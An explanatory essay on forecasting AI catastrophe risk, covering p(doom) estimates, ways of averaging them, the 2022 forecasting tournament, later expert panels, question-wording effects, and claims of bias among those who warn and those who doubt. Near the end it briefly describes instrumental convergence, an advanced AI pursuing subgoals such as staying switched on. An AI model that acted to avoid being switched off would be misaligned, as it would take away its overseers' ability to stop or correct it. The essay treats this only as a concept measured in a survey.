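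Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this for events that happen often enough or soon enough to check, and they recommend forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They are less convinced that numbers improve communication. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Her remark partly supports their argument, but because she gave a number, the experts could tell that she meant something very different by "optimist".

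A stronger reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one. For example, suppose that evacuating a town below an old dam would cost $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm if the dam failed. If the council decides on cost alone and doesn't evacuate, it is acting as though the chance of failure is below 2%, even if no one has mentioned a probability. That figure is only an upper limit, and a council may have reasons other than cost. But saying "we can't know the probability" doesn't settle whether to evacuate.

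Narayanan and Kapoor imply numbers too. They write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which puts that figure near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Commenters under their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Another commenter was also right to point out that restrictions may have enormous downsides.

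The two authors justify treating high and low estimates differently by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. The principle can also count against AI companies, because a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

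Alexander criticizes a cruder argument, that because nobody knows what will happen, we'll probably be fine. In one version, someone lists a hundred possible futures, only one of which is extinction, and concludes that its chance is 1%. But the answer depends on how someone divides up the futures. Listing ten ways for humanity to die and ten for it to survive would give 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't infer safety from uncertainty. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one.

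### How averaging changes the headline

Since individual estimates differ so much, researchers often combine them, and the method they choose can matter more than any single forecaster's opinion. For example, if forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are given equal weight, their arithmetic mean is 5.05%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. A newspaper could report either figure as the average view.

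Whether the arithmetic or the geometric mean is right depends on what the two forecasts represent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns a ball will come from. One urn has 1 black ball in 1,000 and the other has 100 in 1,000. The chance of drawing a black ball is the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, and anyone who bet as though it were the geometric mean, 1%, would lose money over time. The geometric mean makes more sense if the forecasts are two rough estimates of the same quantity, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

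The geometric means of the probabilities of two possible outcomes can add up to less than 100%, though. The chances of *no* catastrophe, 99.9% and 90%, have a geometric mean of 94.8%, which adds up to only 95.8% with the 1% for a catastrophe. Statisticians can fix this by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives a 1.04% chance of catastrophe. Supporters of this method say that it has performed well on large sets of ordinary forecasting questions. But a single forecaster who answers 0% still makes the result zero. With the arithmetic mean, one person in a group of ten who answers 100% keeps the average at 10% or higher, whatever the others answer.

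*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, gives the clearest example of how much these choices matter. Bates surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of websites that often discuss AI risk, using a six-step model adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Respondents estimated the chance of each step towards a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, assuming that someone had built human-level AI and that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the typical answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied together one randomly chosen answer for each step. The headline result was 1.6%, and the risk was below 3% in about half the simulations.

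The simulated risks cluster at the low end because one very low answer makes the product small, however high the other answers are. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. If two of the steps are instead 20% and 100%, which also average 60%, the risk falls to 2.6%.

Critics of the essay questioned its choice of average. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the odds, whereas the arithmetic mean of the simulations was about 9.6%. Bates had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why humans see no alien civilisations, where averages can mislead. If there is a 50% chance of a million civilisations nearby and a 50% chance of none, the average is 500,000, even though finding none would be unsurprising. Averaging probabilities doesn't cause this problem, because a 50% chance of no risk and a 50% chance of a 20% risk amount to a 10% risk. For someone deciding whether to take a bet, 9.6% is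 therefore the better summary of the simulations.

Another objection is that the simulation mixed answers from different people. Imagine one respondent who answers 20% at every step and another who answers 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.8%, because most of the mixtures contain several low answers. Mixing would be appropriate if a person's answers at different steps were unrelated. But someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to stop, and Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down when the steps are closely linked. In reply, Bates calculated the result with each respondent's answers kept together.

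| How the survey answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

So the same survey supports estimates from 1.6% to 17.3%, and none of them is more accurate than the opinions of the 42 people surveyed. The main recommendation in Bates's essay, which Schukraft lists as a third-prize winner in the 2023 contest, doesn't depend on the disputed figure. If the true risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which. Similarly, a homeowner who learns that a local electrician left dangerous wiring in some houses should find out who wired hers before deciding how much insurance to buy.

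### What a usable estimate must state

An estimate is hard to use if readers don't know what event it covers. On Metaculus, the crowd gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, but they thought this definition was too weak for the forecast to matter much for policy. A definition of catastrophe can instead be too strict to verify. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that nobody could ever confirm a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, because humanity might still recover later. Forecasters usually define a global catastrophe more narrowly, but in a way that would let observers agree on whether one had happened.

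The estimate also needs a time frame, as the misreporting of Hubinger's ten-year figure showed. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that p(doom) typically means the chance of extinction this century, so a high figure does not necessarily mean a high risk in the next ten years.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter just as much. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from the chance of extinction once transformative AI exists, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If the chance of extinction given such AI is 10%, and the chance that anyone builds it this century is 50%, it adds only 5 percentage points to p(doom). Forecasters should also say what they assume people will do about the danger. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that it would be foolish to stop preparing to deflect asteroids just because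 our ability to deflect them makes the risk small. The risk without precautions is harder to define for AI, since companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters can give separate figures for different policies instead of choosing a single baseline.

A range shows how much the probability would change under other assumptions the forecaster finds reasonable. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI doom. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because she knows the odds. If she doesn't know how many pockets the wheel has, she faces uncertainty as well. She might give a 3% chance of winning in both cases, but in the second she should revise that estimate much faster as she watches the wheel spin.

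Finally, the forecaster should give reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect numbers from researchers, but they praise forecasting exercises that publish the participants' arguments. A useful forecast might give a 2% chance, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 8%, that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2040, assuming no new international limits on AI development. The forecaster would then explain which step she considers least likely and what would change her mind. Critics who think 2% is far too high or too low would then know which assumption to dispute.

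## How accurate are the people who forecast AI risk?

The largest tournament to test forecasts of this kind was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate.

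### The 2022 tournament

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also offered prizes for good written arguments.

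The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The threshold for a catastrophe was the usual 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the medians for all 88 superforecasters and for the 30 or so experts who specialised in AI:

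| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Even the experts' medians are far below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Still, the superforecasters took AI risk seriously. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

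Months of debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because events might not prove them wrong for a long time. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates of risk.

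That last pattern counts a little against those who warn if people who understand their peers' opinions are also better at judging distant risks, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they predicted other superforecasters more accurately, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

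The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, saw only part of the tournament but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that many superforecasters assumed recent progress was the usual hype, and that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions, leaving too little time for a few central disagreements. The 12% figure therefore comes from a few people who cared enough about the subject to stay, and it may not be typical of AI researchers.

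### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known (the 172 include versions of the same question for different dates). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

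| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better in every row. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who didn't expect it was likely to be wrong on all four. The olympiad result alone is about 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecasts, which is probably closer to the real weight of the evidence.

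An earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. The experts' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

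Part of the experts' advantage may come from a general optimism about technology, though. They also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more.

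Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not enough to beat the trend rule. The questions favored these rules, since many concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rules are also of little use for forecasting an AI catastrophe because, unlike with benchmark scores, there is no series of past catastrophes to extend.

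### Why short-range accuracy favours neither side

The Institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

The most accurate quarter's estimate of the risk from AI was not far above or below everyone else's, so neither sceptics nor the people who warn about AI can claim that good forecasters share their view. Because the correlation is zero, the short-range record doesn't help show which long-range estimates are right, and it doesn't suggest that the truth lies somewhere in the middle.

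The test was also weak. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so someone could score well by forecasting hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The two camps had also mostly agreed about the near future, so the results could do little to favour either side. A passage that a commenter quoted under the Institute's announcement describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 short-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

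Faster progress brings dangerous AI closer, so the olympiad result and the benchmark scores should make superforecasters more worried, though perhaps not by much. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of human extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. So even superforecasters who accepted that AGI would arrive by 2070 would remain much less worried than the experts. The superforecasters doubted that a powerful AI would have the motive to kill everyone, or that it could reach the millions of people who live in remote places.

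*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly accurate, so people can evidently expect disaster without exaggerating what AI will do in the next year. This doesn't show whether they are right about what a much more capable AI would do. *Is it so much to ask* notes that there is little evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

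AI systems that make forecasts don't yet solve this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But nobody knows how well they do on less common kinds, such as conditional questions about what would follow if some other event happened, and most forecasts of AI risk are conditional.

A more informative set of questions can be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

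### What a newer panel expects

Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

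The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median probability given for a major AI harm event by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

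These numbers are high, but the threshold for a harm event was fairly low, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A plane crash could meet the first condition, and Amodei's imagined botnet would meet the second. Quoting the 62% to support a warning about extinction would confuse an event that could kill as few as 50 people with one that kills eight billion.

For a global catastrophe that AI directly causes, the Institute asked for separate forecasts under different assumptions about progress. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

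| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A critic who is sure that progress will be slow can accept everything in the table and still think the risk this century is about 2%. That isn't negligible, since the superforecasters gave roughly the same estimate in 2022 without assuming slow progress.

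The AI experts the Institute asked in 2022 gave 12% with no condition attached, while those it asked in 2026 gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress. The drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups were different people, and the earlier one was small and full of people already interested in existential risk.

Superforecasters' views about the speed of AI do seem to have changed. In the previous survey, in April and May 2026, their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also compares people's ratings of AI's likely impact in 2040 with the ratings they gave nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' ratings had risen by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20.

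Both groups may still be underestimating AI progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

The next survey, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that under the "rapid" scenario, the same one that carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100. That is ten years more than under slow progress. A person can expect both great danger and great benefits from AI.

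### How the wording of a question changes the answer

All these medians depend on the wording of the question, sometimes heavily. The most extreme example is from a public survey accompanying the 2022 tournament. When the Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* points out that the first answer is 750,000 times the second.

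The second version differed in both format and examples, so this survey can't show which difference mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer was better. People asked for a percentage may be tempted to pick a number between 1 and 99, and a list of freak accidents may tempt them to treat extinction as another one.

An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates enormously. The tournament's results give the employee some support, since the median superforecaster, answering in percentages, put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. But superforecasters might still have given different numbers in another format.

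AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited, that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

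An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the researchers' beliefs about AI can't easily explain a gap of 69 years. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. The second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although the question was only about feasibility.

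A subtler change in the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that can do every task, the first method put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 comes from weighting the two methods equally, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

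The survey's answers about extinction are inconsistent. One group of researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen *because humans couldn't control advanced AI*, and their median was 10%. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it excludes cases such as people deliberately using AI to kill. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The two medians were the same in 2022, and the 10% that Nolan set beside Hubinger's figure came from the narrower question. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the broader question left the median at 5%, which suggests that many respondents weren't thinking carefully about time.

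Sometimes the error is in how a forecast is reported. In November 2025, the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The Institute had instead asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best match for what had happened.

A panellist's forecast of the panel's vote can easily differ from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she believes rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Reporting 36% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by more than half.

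Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem, titotal explained it at length, and the Institute corrected its report. Its staff reasonably defended the question itself, saying that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless somebody later decides whether progress was rapid, and that a panel vote is one way to decide. They also said the error didn't affect the report's main findings. But at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, so the 23% probably mixes answers to two different questions, and correcting the text can't separate them. titotal would have asked for the plain probability first and for the vote afterwards.

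The catastrophe forecasts of 2026 don't have this fault, because the Institute asked panellists to assume a scenario rather than predict a vote. But another of Bouchard's objections may still apply to them. In the 2025 survey, even the "slow" scenario included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that could handle half of all freelance programming jobs that take about eight hours. If that is the lowest option on offer, respondents may take it as the least that could happen. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario.

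### Past forecasts by those who warn and those who doubt

Either side can list many of the other's failed predictions, so a fair comparison needs a rule for choosing which forecasts to include. This table includes only forecasts that named a date and an event or quantity, and only if the date has passed or the event has happened. The first four come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that records and grades prominent predictions.

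| Forecast | Who made it | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI has changed the job but not replaced them | Expected too much |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Graded as missed | Expected too much |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Graded as missed | Expected too much |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Graded as missed | Expected too much |
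| Costliest AI training run by 2024: $35 million | Superforecasters, 2022 | GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million | Expected too little |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025: 2.3% | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reached gold standard that month | Expected too little |
| Even odds by 2045 that AI can prove theorems fit for top journals | AI researchers, 2023 | AI was solving important open problems by August 2026 | Expected too little |

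Hinton, Amodei and Musk have all warned about catastrophic AI, and their wrong forecasts are a fair reason to doubt the dates such people give. Forecasters who gave progress low probabilities have done no better. The predictions that came too early are mostly about AI taking over people's work, while those that came too late are about what AI can do in a test, a proof or a laboratory. Passing a medical exam is easier than replacing a doctor, so a forecaster who treats the two as the same will predict the replacement too early or the exam pass too late.

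The table can't give either side a success rate, because AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true, a prediction of olympiad gold by 2025, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. None of the seven forecasts in the table is about a catastrophe, so they test people's judgement of what AI can do, and only indirectly their judgement of the danger.

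Several well-known claims about AI can't be graded for accuracy. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it about nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had given no probability or date, so this wasn't a failed forecast, though critics often cite it as a false alarm. Gary Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall" can't be graded either, because he didn't name a result that AI would fail to reach by a certain year. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, does give dates, but its decisive events begin in 2027 and can't be checked before then.

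Claims about AI's limits can also be right when made and wrong soon afterwards. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people at forecasting social and political events. He also suspected they might be the wrong tool, because they didn't seem able to produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) still thinks the first claim was probably true at the time, but he has withdrawn the second. His observation about the models of 2025 was sound, but language models now solve important open problems in mathematics.

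In a later comment on titotal's article, Bouchard made a sceptical forecast that people can check, putting the chance that AI will have the abilities in the panel's "slow" scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. If AI does have them by then, that will be a far worse miss than the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad. Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone has the same deadline, but he said only "could", so reaching 2031 without such a disaster won't prove him wrong.

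## Are those who warn, or those who dismiss warnings, biased?

Because track records favour neither side, each tends to attribute the other's estimates to its motives or the people it associates with. Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for money. Others accept that the warnings are sincere but suggest that people who were already worried may have chosen this work, that colleagues may have talked one another into their fears, or that engineers may be speaking about things they never studied. Sceptics face similar accusations.

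### The commercial charge

The best-known dispute over commercial motives began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures, not clothes on a chair, and said he was "deeply afraid". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

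Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulations to its own advantage. In Sacks's version, Anthropic frightens governments into passing laws that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. This can happen, because much of the cost of obeying a law is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.14% for one that earns $7 billion, which was roughly Anthropic's annual rate at the time.

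Whether Anthropic was doing this depends on which laws it supported. The main one was California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers. This is a good answer for startups, but it doesn't cover companies just above the threshold. The law also required little change from Anthropic, which wrote when endorsing the bill that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed.

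However, Anthropic had been lukewarm about a stricter bill the year before. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that the earlier bill's precise tests were too rigid and would soon have become outdated. A company that wanted to burden its competitors with paperwork would have had more reason to like the stricter bill. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with wanting light rules for large developers, which may be self-interested but isn't what Sacks alleged.

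The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker complained on Sacks's podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI. Baker worried that this hostility fed opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. His complaint complicates the claim that fear is good marketing. The same warning could impress corporate customers and alarm voters, but a critic would then have to show that the company gains more from the marketing than it loses from the political trouble.

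Sacks also argued that a regulator would make AI models wait in line for testing and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Neither argument depends on anyone's motives, so readers can judge both without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

### How sincere people can be biased

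Suppose 100 out of 1,000 machine-learning students worry about an AI catastrophe. Half of the worried students go into AI safety research, and so do 2% of the others. The profession then has 50 worried members and 18 unworried ones. This means 74% of its members are worried, compared with 10% of the students, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

Something like this happened at Anthropic. Its seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), so we would expect its staff to be concerned. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more could be true because experience makes people more concerned, or because the most worried people arrived first and rose highest. Selection can also hide concern. People who think the work is reckless may refuse to join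 an AI company, or leave one as Coxon did, and a survey of its staff would miss them.

Conformity is harder to detect from outside. In his speech, Clark recalled years of calling his friend Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say, "I am worried that you continue to be right." Amodei would reply that there was very little time. They may well have been right, since they had expected more computing power to bring much more capable AI, and it did. But two people who shared a mistake could have had the same conversations. Staff at the leading companies disagree about what to do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some insiders think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. This disagreement is some evidence against conformity,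 but both groups accept that the danger is serious, which is the belief outsiders most want to test.

People can also trust experts on questions outside their field. Ball complains that hardly anyone asked where the claims came from after Coxon's resignation, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The interviewer answered only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton endorsed the 10% figure on *Newsnight*.

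Their complaint is fair, and Hinton more or less conceded it. *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes him as adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But the same limit applies to an AI researcher who is sure extinction won't happen, and to linguists and science writers. It would be more useful to divide a warning into parts and ask different people about each. AI researchers can say whether the next models are likely to find software flaws by themselves, and people who run power grids can say how long a town would be without electricity if one of those flaws were used to attack the grid.

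### The matching charges against sceptics

Sacks had money at stake too. A New York Times investigation found that he had kept 449 AI-related investments while advising the president on AI, according to SFist's *Trump's SF AI and Crypto Czar David Sacks Apparently Enriching Himself* (2025). Sacks had said he sold his AI holdings before taking the job. His disclosures listed many of the companies as hardware or software firms, though they marketed themselves as AI firms. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a critic who called his government ethics waivers a "sham". Sacks said the Times had spent months on unfounded accusations, and his lawyers said it had ignored the ethics guidance he received, according to The Block's *AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025). Even if he broke no rule, an investor in AI startups stands to lose money when regulation slows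 them down.

The industry also spends heavily on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that campaigned to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who proposed them. The $180 million includes donations from Anthropic, so it doesn't measure how much sceptics spent. OpenAI is hard to place on either side, because its chief scientist called for extreme caution while groups it backed were fighting regulation.

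Sceptics without investments may still assume that tomorrow will resemble today. This assumption usually works well, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. But it fails when something changes quickly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes an AI expert who thought that language models lacked the reasoning needed to "synthesise new knowledge". By November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. People who warn make a similar assumption when they extend a steep line on a graph, because they expect the rate of change to stay the same.

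Reputations can make this worse. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who pioneered the same technology as Hinton and puts it below 1%. Both have defended their positions in public, so either would be embarrassed to move to 30%.

### Do sceptics know less about AI safety?

Another charge against sceptics is that they don't know the arguments they reject. Field's survey tests this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

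Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue certain subgoals whatever their final goal is. Staying switched on is an example, because a system that is off can't achieve anything. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of the concept or knew only its name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

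The people who knew least about these concepts worried least. Another of the four was *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Most of the links between familiarity and opinion were weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

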